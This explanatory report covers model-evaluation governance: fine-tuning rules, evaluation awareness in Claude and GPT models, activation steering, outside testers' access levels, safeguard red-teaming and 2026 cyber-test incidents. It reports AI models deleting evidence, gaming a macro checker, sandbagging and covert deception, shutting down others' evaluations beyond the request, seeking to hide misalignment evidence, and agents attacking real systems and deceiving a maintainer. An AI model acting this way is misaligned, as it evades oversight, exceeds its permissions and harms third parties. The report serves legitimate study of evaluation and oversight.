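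OpenAI is now closing that service. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it cut off those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum. Tessl, a software company, wrote after the announcement that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services.

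The closure removes a route for abuse and also one of the few ways outsiders could study how fine-tuning changes a closed OpenAI model.

### What people who modify a model need to be told

Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to make it dangerous, but they can do so by accident. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened models' safety training. Suppose the software company behind the loan assistant fine-tunes its model on old loan files to improve the wording of its letters. This works, but the model also becomes more willing to reveal other applicants' details. The company has no reason to check for that change unless someone has warned it.

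The paper's proposals for what developers should pass on would help the company. It needs to know the model's capabilities and limitations, which modifications are likely to raise risk, and which the developer prohibits. It also needs tests it can repeat on the modified model, clear version numbers to identify the model it started from, and somewhere to report incidents. If the developer can see that a customer's fine-tuning has probably weakened the safeguards, it should tell the customer.

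OpenAI published the results of its worst-case training of gpt-oss and warned that businesses might have to add their own safeguards to match the protection built into its products. But the criteria for High are private, so a company that trains gpt-oss on biology research cannot check its new model against them. METR also noted that the threat OpenAI studied would not include a biology start-up that did major retraining and then released the new weights for others to build on.

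### Regulating the people who modify models

Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out three options, which governments can combine:

| Option | Examples | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put duties on those who modify models | Registering, testing the modified model, reporting incidents | A regulator can act directly against a risky modification | Many small firms come under regulation, and they may lack the access or information to comply |
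| Put duties on the original developer | Testing what modifications could do, monitoring and vetting customers, sharing information | The rules cover few companies, mostly well-resourced ones | Developers can't foresee every modification and may ban useful ones |
| Make no new rules | Voluntary guidance, clarifying who is liable for harm | Little added burden | The incentive to reduce risk may be too weak |

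A developer can't monitor or cut off someone who has downloaded the model, so releasing the weights rules out much of the second option. Testing before release, as OpenAI did, is one of the few duties that would still work.

The main objection to the first option is cost. Williams and colleagues accept that regulation tends to be hardest on small firms. Some might leave the market or never enter it, and others might ignore the rules because they can't afford to comply or don't expect anyone to check. There are also many such firms. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI models grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. If all such firms had to produce detailed safety arguments, there might not be enough experts to write them or enough regulators to read them.

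The cost of the duties is unknown, and the paper leaves their economic effects to future research. It describes verifiable cases in which a modified model caused harm as "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because harm is difficult to trace to a modification. It recommends starting with voluntary guidance and including rules on modifications in any regulation of the original developers. Modifiers would face direct duties only if harm continued.

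The EU exempts nearly all companies that modify general-purpose models from a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed threshold instead, according to the law firm Freshfields. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few current modifications are likely to reach the one-third mark.

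This rule spares small firms, but computing power is a poor measure of the danger. For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the original training compute would be about 700,000 hours on an H100 chip. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. That research also covered other techniques, and most of the improvements it studied raised a model's performance as much as multiplying its training compute by more than five.

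The paper's own proposal considers what the modifier did and knew, and would apply only to models that are already regulated. A modifier would have to register if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or if it had other reasons to believe that the risk might have become unacceptable. It would also have to show either that the risk had not risen that far or that it had dealt with it. The software company improving its letters would normally be exempt. METR's biology start-up probably would not be, even if it left the refusals alone, because the paper suggests that regulators could treat heavy computing use and a large gain in a high-risk field as warning signs. A third suggested sign is an explicit warning from the original developer, which a modifier can act on only if the developer has given one.

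## Testing models that recognise tests

OpenAI's worst-case training measured what a model can do, while other tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deletes evidence of its own misconduct when nobody seems to be watching. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would.

Suppose the software company writes 100 fake emails asking its loan assistant for another applicant's salary, and the assistant refuses all 100. It might refuse real requests at the bank too, or the emails might look fake and the model might be more careful with anything that looks like a test. It would get a perfect score either way, so another thousand emails of the same kind wouldn't show the company which is true. The company has to change whether the model recognises the test, either by making the emails more realistic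 or by altering the model.

A model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, so recognition doesn't always spoil the result. A tester therefore needs to know how often the model recognises tests and how much that changes its behaviour. Sometimes a developer abandons a test instead. Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 covering blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The company expected that the model had also recognised many of the tests without saying so.

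### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). A language model acting as an automated auditor tested Sonnet 4.5 in invented scenarios. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because something looked like a test or a trick.

Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week to test an early version of Sonnet 4.5. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that specialises in detecting deception by AI models, found unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The two groups used different scenarios, so these rates depend on the tests as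 much as on the model.

The Institute also asked Sonnet 4.5 to distinguish tests from real use, and it did about as well as earlier models. It may therefore have been more inclined to mention tests but no better at recognising them. In that case, earlier models may have recognised many tests and acted as if they were real. Anthropic also raises this possibility.

Apollo saw no strategic deception from Sonnet 4.5, while the rate for comparison models reached 12% on some tasks. But in at least some cases Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo couldn't rule out that this partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rate.

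Anthropic tried to find out by suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested. Its researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this recognition. For one direction, they gave the model a prompt saying that the assistant was undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and another saying that it was having a conversation with a user. They then subtracted the second set of activations from the first, which left a direction that should roughly represent being in a test rather than a conversation. They made four directions this way and took ten more from a sparse autoencoder, including a feature for fake or suspicious content. Then, while the model worked through a scenario, they pushed its activations away from one of these directions at every token.

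They counted misaligned actions, here meaning things like deleting incriminating files or sabotaging research:

| Scenarios | How often the unaltered model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered model | Misaligned actions with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 opportunities to misbehave for its own benefit | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
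| Opportunities to commit financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Altering activations might make any model behave badly, so the researchers also suppressed ten random autoencoder features as a control. This produced no misaligned actions on the first set of scenarios, which is good evidence that the choice of direction mattered. The random features matched the other autoencoder features in strength, but the control is less exact for the four directions made from prompts, which varied in strength.

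In one scenario, the model had been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students and had a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Normally it refused to delete it, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the "test rather than conversation" direction, it deleted the evidence. This suggests that the model had recognised the test without saying so, and that recognising it had affected its behaviour. But the altered model, unusually, did not reason about whether it should delete the evidence, so the intervention may simply have made it think less well.

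Even with its recognition of tests suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than the unaltered Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and over 40% of the second. Suppression affected an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 more, and that version sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the first set. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some, but not all, of the improvement during training. Zvi reached a similar conclusion in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, an outside commentary on the card. He pointed out that the model had also improved on tests whose situations could easily occur in real use, so it couldn't have recognised them as tests.

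A model may behave better when it recognises a test even if it isn't scheming to pass. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The score could still mislead people who rely on it, because the model may not be reminded of those principles in ordinary use.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, recognised tests without saying so. The researchers used an activation verbalizer, a tool that turns activations into written descriptions, similar to the natural language autoencoders that helped auditors find a hidden objective. They applied it just before each reply, and another model checked the descriptions for signs that Mythos Preview took the situation for a test.

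The answer depended on what they counted:

| Unit | Share showing evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| A single turn by the model | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear |
| A conversation | About 29% |
| A whole investigation, which may contain dozens of conversations | More than half |

The card's headline figure is 29%. The figure for whole investigations may be inflated, because some ended with a "debrief" that discussed evaluation openly. In most of the 7.6% of turns, the model showed awareness of being tested only in its activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports a split of 6.5% unspoken and 0.8% spoken.

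In one scenario, for example, the model played a shopping assistant for a darknet market and was asked to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused, and in its written reasoning it discussed nuclear proliferation as if the request were real. But the verbalizer's description of its activations mentioned a safety evaluation.

Those descriptions could have been wrong, so Anthropic ran the same check on 465 transcripts of its staff using the model for coding. Only seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs of evaluation awareness. The tool evidently gives few false readings in ordinary coding work, although it might give more in real situations as dramatic as the tests.

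The researchers then suppressed three directions in an earlier version of the model: one for recognising a test, one for being under observation, and one for behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly in helping people with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The altered model still behaved better overall than unaltered versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

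Anthropic now uses this method to decide when its own staff may use a model. Before letting Mythos Preview act as an agent on internal systems, the company tested it for 24 hours, including a version with suppressed evaluation awareness, and found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. But the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using early versions under monitoring. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful.

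Anthropic blames the miss partly on how hard it is to simulate very long sessions. Suppressing evaluation awareness can't help if the test never puts the model in the kind of situation where it goes wrong.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

Outside testers can't normally run these experiments on a closed model. At best, they may be able to read its reasoning and look for patterns. According to OpenAI, Apollo had rate-limited access to GPT-5's reasoning when it tested the model in 2025. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, half the rate of OpenAI's earlier model o3, and it showed less awareness of being tested in the runs where it acted covertly. This is only a correlation, so recognising a test may have made GPT-5 behave better, or the scenarios that looked most realistic may also have offered the strongest incentives to misbehave.

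Editing a model's reasoning can separate these explanations. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo removed passages of o3's reasoning about whether it was being tested, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Apollo Research cited these figures in May 2026 when it argued that outside evaluators need deeper access. A model capable of deception, it said, could behave well in tests and differently afterwards, and more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they recognise a test. Evaluators should therefore assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. Without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to check a developer's claims about whether its model could escape human control.

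Apollo made three recommendations:

- Evaluators should at minimum get raw chains of thought, permission to fine-tune, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and the model's activations.
- A developer that suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests should let outside evaluators test a model altered in the same way.
- More generally, outsiders should get access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

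Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from white-box access. Its evidence is good, but not all of it supports such access. The o3 experiment involved changing the text of the model's reasoning, which a tester could do through an API that allowed those edits. Testers also don't need to see a model's internals to test it with its evaluation awareness suppressed. The developer could offer that model as a separate version, as some already do with helpful-only models, and testers would only need to type prompts.

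That arrangement is weak because the tester would have to trust the developer's choice of direction. To check that choice, the tester would need to see activations, or at least request random directions for comparison. The need for this check is a better reason for white-box access than the o3 result.

Suppressing awareness made no difference to Sonnet 4.5 in the financial-crime scenarios, so the evidence also doesn't support assuming that awareness always affects the result. The assumption is still a sensible precaution, because a tester with only black-box access can't tell which tests are affected. Apollo's second recommendation seems the easiest to justify, because the developer has already built the altered model and most of the extra work is in giving outsiders secure access to it.

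### How far to trust the altered model

Suppressing a direction is a crude operation that does nothing if it is too weak and makes the model write nonsense if it is too strong. Anthropic set the strength for Sonnet 4.5 by trial and error and excluded garbled transcripts. A direction meant to represent "this is a test" might also partly represent "behave ethically". Suppressing it would then weaken the model's ethics directly and overstate the effect of evaluation awareness. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because its prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour, but couldn't rule it out. The method could also understate the effect if the model recognises tests in some form that none of the chosen directions captures.

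The methods for detecting awareness don't agree very well either. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also built a probe from pairs of prompts, but it was somewhat noisy and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. It is hard to say which method was wrong, because no one has an independent record of when a model recognised a test.

In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic said it did not yet understand the mechanisms behind the effect. It thought more systematic ways of setting the strength and checking the model for damage would be important for confidence in such experiments. It still recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release.

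An evaluator can still learn something from an unreliable tool. If a model starts misbehaving when someone suppresses its evaluation awareness, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, evaluators should trust its earlier clean score less. If nothing changes, the result supports the score only slightly, because the intervention may not have suppressed the awareness. Even a perfect version of the method would not be enough, because testers also need to see the model acting normally in realistic, high-stakes situations. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that understanding its behaviour in contrived tests can't replace this.

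### What METR needed to know about GPT-5's reasoning

Reading a model's raw chain of thought is simpler than altering its activations, and it can expose a model that openly discusses cheating or underperforming. Without access to that reasoning, even a rival developer has trouble interpreting a test. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with other companies' models but didn't know how much evaluation awareness had affected the comparison, because it generally couldn't see those models' reasoning.

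According to OpenAI, METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 in 2025, with background information on the model and access to its reasoning in some of the tests. METR used a monitor based on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to review 789 runs, and it found no clear evidence of sandbagging. When METR's staff read some of the reasoning themselves, they saw GPT-5 sometimes reason about being in a test and change its approach to suit the type of test. It correctly identified the METR task in one run but guessed the wrong test or the wrong evaluator in others. The monitoring also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

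The result on sandbagging depended on facts that METR couldn't observe. If training had penalised GPT-5 for writing about deliberate failure, a lack of such writing in 789 runs would mean little. OpenAI might also have known of a technique that greatly improved the model's scores. So METR asked for assurances, which OpenAI summarised in the GPT-5 system card:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
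|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged GPT-5 to hide relevant information or otherwise made the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| GPT-5 was not far better than existing models at sandbagging or sabotaging research | The measured abilities fitted the trend from scaling up training, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
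| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

METR thought that faking the results undetected would take an unlikely jump in the model's abilities, and these answers gave it reason to believe there had been no such jump. It also pointed out that the evaluation had come too late for some purposes, because a dangerous model could cause harm inside OpenAI, or thieves could steal its weights, before METR got access.

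A few months later, METR asked for similar assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also asked whether OpenAI relied on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without human oversight. METR did not independently verify the answers, and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

This time METR had 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. A monitor checked 51 of them for sandbagging and flagged seven, all false alarms. Staff read the other 30. The monitor had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it would probably miss some real ones. METR expected that the model could easily recognise METR's tasks as tests. METR found no sign that the model had underperformed on purpose, but wasn't sure it would have found direct evidence if the model had.

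Written reasoning is more useful for detecting some kinds of misbehaviour than others. In its 2025 research, METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from that reasoning what the model was doing. A simple trick may need no written reasoning. Anthropic described a training exercise in which Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are small programs inside a document. The model used them anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the variable was meant to fool an automated checker, but the model had written nothing about a checker. Anthropic didn't test whether such hidden reasoning had caused the behaviour.

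### When training changes what a model writes

Training can affect what a model writes as well as what it does. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. Suppose another developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applies the penalty to its chain of thought too. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them.

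Someone who counted only the shortcuts discussed in the reasoning would see an improvement whether the model took fewer shortcuts or just mentioned fewer of them. In the second case, the model would behave as badly as before and be harder to catch.

METR's first assurance was meant to rule out this problem. An outside reader can't learn from the transcripts alone whether a model has stopped taking shortcuts or only stopped mentioning them. The reader needs to know what the developer rewarded and penalised, and whether the penalties also applied to the model's reasoning. Even an honest assurance may be wrong if the developer hasn't noticed its own mistake. An assurance would be more useful if the developer explained both what it intended and how it checked for such mistakes.

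In the system card, Anthropic disclosed that an incident affecting Mythos Preview and other recent models could have inadvertently influenced how those models use their reasoning. It still described the reasoning as generally readable and predictive of the model's actions, and left the details of the incident to a separate risk report. Someone who read only the system card would know to be cautious about the reasoning but would not have enough detail to judge how cautious to be.

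### What newer system cards disclose

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model recognises tests and reasons about grading at significant rates, sometimes without saying so, and introduces more detailed measurements of both. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic says this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far, but considers the trend worth watching.

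OpenAI told METR more about GPT-5.6 Sol than a customer could learn by using it. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

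The Sonnet 5 card gives the software company behind the loan assistant a reason to be careful with the scores from Anthropic's behavioural tests. The company can't itself suppress the model's evaluation awareness, so it has to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the effects are modest. However, it can run old loan applications through the assistant. Real applications probably look less like a test than invented ones do, and Mythos Preview showed almost no evaluation awareness in ordinary coding work. But old applications are unlikely to include the rare situations that the invented scenarios were designed to cover.

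## Giving outside testers deeper access

Developers have sometimes given outside testers access to more than the public product. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attack their safeguards using unreleased software and internal documents. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the access included non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

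### Safeguard tests in 2025

Many of the safeguards were classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block harmful content. The testers looked especially for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. The table draws on OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

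| | OpenAI with CAISI | OpenAI with the UK institute | Anthropic with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Access beyond the public product | Early access to ChatGPT Agent | Prototype safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance, the safety monitors' chains of thought, and some protections switched off | Prototype safeguards, models with anything from no protection to full protection, design details, known vulnerabilities and live classifier scores |
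| Kinds of flaw | Security holes that could let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites | Universal jailbreaks, and configuration errors that let harmful content escape moderation | Prompt injection (hidden instructions in the input), universal jailbreaks and disguised harmful requests |
| Number | 2 | More than a dozen detailed reports | Not published |
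| Time to fix | Within one business day | Not published | Not published |

CAISI first thought that other protections in ChatGPT Agent made the two bugs it had found useless to an attacker, and a tester who stopped there would have reported them as harmless. After more work, CAISI developed an attack that succeeded about half the time.

The one-day repair is probably a best case, since OpenAI had two specific flaws to fix in a product it ran itself. Weaknesses in a classifier can take longer to fix. From May to August 2025, OpenAI and the UK institute met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI responded to some reports with engineering fixes, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by training the classifiers further. Anthropic patched some flaws individually, but one universal jailbreak led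 it to restructure its safeguards.

Both companies say the deeper access made testing more effective. Anthropic says its documents let testers target likely weak points instead of searching blindly. OpenAI says the UK institute found failures that a malicious user without such access would have found much harder to discover. An ordinary attacker could therefore have done less than the number of flaws suggests. For example, OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts. By the end of the work, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would probably have set off enough warnings to be banned if the system had been on.

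No second team attacked the same safeguards using only the public product, so nobody knows how many of these flaws such a team would have found. Neither company lists the model's activations or gradients among what it shared, so the tests are also weak evidence for the value of white-box access.

### Three levels of access

Each company described its package of access in its own way, which makes the packages hard to compare. Charnock and colleagues proposed three standard levels in January 2026:

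| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: versions saved during training, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, safety classifiers on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over how the model picks its words, output probabilities, classifier responses | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to the classifiers |
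| Information | Topics left out of the training data, the system prompt, statements about internal tests, the design and performance of safeguards | Tool configurations, settings used when the model runs, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | A breakdown of the training data, the design of the software around the model, full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
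| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, when the decision to release depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could clearly offer level 2 access today. They cite the classifier scores and safeguard details that government testers received in 2025 as examples of that level.

A tester at level 2 can fine-tune the model but learns no more about its training data than a tester at level 1. More information about the data comes only at higher levels. This is a weakness if the aim is to find a hidden objective, because auditors had searched the training data when they found the objective Anthropic had planted in a model. The levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, though, and a developer can offer more of one kind of access without granting everything in the next level.

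More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. A tester who sees output probabilities needs fewer samples for a reliable score, which helps when time is short. A developer that wants to keep its training methods secret could share less information and give deeper access to the model instead. But a tester with one week may not have time to read full internal reports. And Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors to be very hard to find with black-box access, even for someone who has the whole training set.

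Deeper access can also help testers identify false alarms. With more time and context, they can rerun a test that gave an alarming result and find out whether the result came from the model or from a mistake in the test.

### The EU Code and the one-week test

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that the Code lets "appropriate" mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and match their three access levels to those terms.

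The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Under the Code, evaluation teams should get the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where these suit the risk and the method. For monitoring after release, a signatory must give outside evaluators access to the model's chain of thought and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators probably need the same access before release, since the security risk and cost are similar.

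The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week, a quarter of the time given in the Code. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days. Neither test would be long enough to reach level 1, however good the access to the model was. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

A week is not automatically a breach, because the Code refers to "most" evaluations and a developer could argue that its own is an exception. The wording on model access is even looser. If best practice means what developers generally accept, they can keep the standard low by all offering little access. The Code partly guards against this, because following best practice may not be enough to comply.

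AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum conditions, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation covers. Where relevant, it recommends that evaluators also get the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends that testers be able to fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune. If the company behind the loan assistant can retrain the model on old loan files, a tester who can't retrain it may miss problems that the company's retraining causes.

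Neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies exactly what access each test needs, so the tester and developer have to negotiate it each time.

### How secure access works

To give a tester deep access without handing over the weights, a developer usually provides a restricted interface. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and opens an account that works only with an agreed version and agreed functions, and only until the test ends. The tester might send a prompt and ask for the activations at one layer, or upload a file for fine-tuning. The server carries out the request, records it and returns the permitted result.

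The results can still reveal confidential information about the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which output probabilities revealed details of a model's architecture, and say that access to activations and gradients makes reverse engineering easier. The developer can limit how much of this output a tester gets, but that makes some tests less precise or impossible.

On-site work suits material that is too sensitive to send, such as source code or full incident records. The developer screens the testers and gives them a room, company machines and only the files they need. It may ban wireless connections on their own devices, escort them around the building and log every file they open. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use such arrangements for inspections.

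Both methods protect the developer better than the tester. If a developer sees a private test's questions, those questions could end up in its next model's training data, making the test much less useful. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue for protecting both sides' secrets and explore cryptography and special hardware as ways to do it.

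Charnock and colleagues suggest secure enclaves as one such tool. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read, and running programs in one is called confidential computing. With controls on what may leave the enclave, a test could work roughly like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a test program and on the results it may export, such as scores but not raw activations.
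2. The computer loads the program into an enclave, and the chip produces a signed record of exactly which code is there.
3. Both sides check the record against the program they agreed on.
4. The developer sends the key to its encrypted weights and the tester sends the key to its encrypted questions. Only the enclave can use the keys.
5. The program runs the test, exports the agreed results and erases everything else.

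This would protect the weights and the questions, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had supplied the right model. For that, the developer would have to publish a digital fingerprint of the weights its customers use, so the enclave could check for a match. Strict export rules would also make it hard to investigate surprises, because an auditor who noticed something odd in the activations might have to negotiate a new export before looking at it closely.

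The technology is not ready for routine use on this scale either. Charnock and colleagues say such tools must become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Existing enclave systems still need everyone involved to be online at the same time. For most tests in the next year or two, a restricted interface with good logging looks more practical.

### The objections to deeper access

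Developers worry most about leaks. A tester who can switch off classifiers learns where they are weak, which would help an attacker. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest tester who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's trade secrets to another.

Charnock and colleagues think that leaks are unlikely and that developers can manage the risk with restricted interfaces, confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and limits on what each tester sees. They rely heavily on practice in other industries, where the secrets may be less valuable to criminals or foreign governments. But excluding outside testers is also risky, because the developer may not learn about a weakness until an attacker finds it.

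Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) start from the security objection in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. With support from Google, they consulted 39 experts and found a stalemate in which developers restrict access because the risks are poorly mapped, and evaluators then lack the information they need.

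Their answer is to match the precautions to the access. They list seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to rate how serious each risk is for six kinds of access, from ordinary queries to training data and computing infrastructure. They then assign technical, procedural or contractual controls to the developer, the evaluator or both. They recommend a shared vocabulary with common access tiers, shared standards for implementing secure access, and regular revision as threats change. The framework covers closed models and private evaluators, but not access by government regulators.

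The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, is more cautious about how much to share. Its 2025 report on outside assessments recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary, protecting training data and model weights, and having assessors show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. It also recommends matching access to the task. Someone checking a developer's results may need the model and documents on the original method, while someone applying a new method typically needs more hands-on time with the model.

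The Forum says that for open-ended tests, a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only models even in their lowest level of access. Their position is more convincing for tests of what a model can do, because refusals can hide an ability almost completely, as they did in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. The released version is the right one for testing whether safeguards hold up in ordinary use.

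A smaller objection is that deeper access takes staff time. Engineers have to set up accounts, supervise visitors and answer questions, and the people who know how to do this may be busy with a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard protocols to reduce the time spent negotiating, and having one person at the company coordinate the work.

They do less to address delay. Twenty business days is a long time to hold back a finished model. Testing earlier avoids the wait, but the model may change so much before release that the results don't apply to the released version. Richer information or deeper model access can speed up some tests, but, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, testers typically need more time to use additional access. A developer could instead bring testers in during training and have them repeat the most important tests on the final version. The UK institute's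 work with OpenAI in 2025 partly followed this approach, since it was not tied to a single launch.

### Tests that reached real systems

A different security problem appeared in July 2026, when the UK institute was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic in simulated computer networks. To see what they could do in realistic conditions, the institute switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks and gave the models live internet access to download tools. Some of the models then acted against real accounts and services outside the simulation.

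*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented people to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

The other two actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) says the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The institute had named the networks that the agents could attack but had not explained how they could use the open internet. It considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

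The test began on 25 July. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI published its account the next day.

OpenAI also described an incident at Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website. A model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found there. Irregular paused the tests and notified those affected.

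These incidents strengthen the security case for controlling outside tests, but not for keeping weights and documents secret. No tester leaked anything about a model in either incident. A restricted interface or an enclave would have protected the weights but not stopped the agents, because the danger came from the tools and connections around the model. Developers' own tests can fail in the same way, as happened that month when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

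In its August post, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside tests, to take place over the following weeks. The review would cover:

- how to identify higher-risk tests and agree on their scope
- when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards
- what to require on isolation, login details, monitoring and stopping a test
- how testers and OpenAI should notify each other of incidents

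This was a plan to reconsider the conditions, and the post imposed no new ones. According to Ticong, Anthropic went further by pausing some outside cyber tests and tightening containment and monitoring.

Some restrictions would make the tests less informative. A model that can't download tools may seem less capable than it would be if an attacker used it with an ordinary internet connection. One compromise is to copy the necessary tools into the test network beforehand and block everything else, although testers would have to guess which tools a model might need.

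### From government testers to embedded assessors

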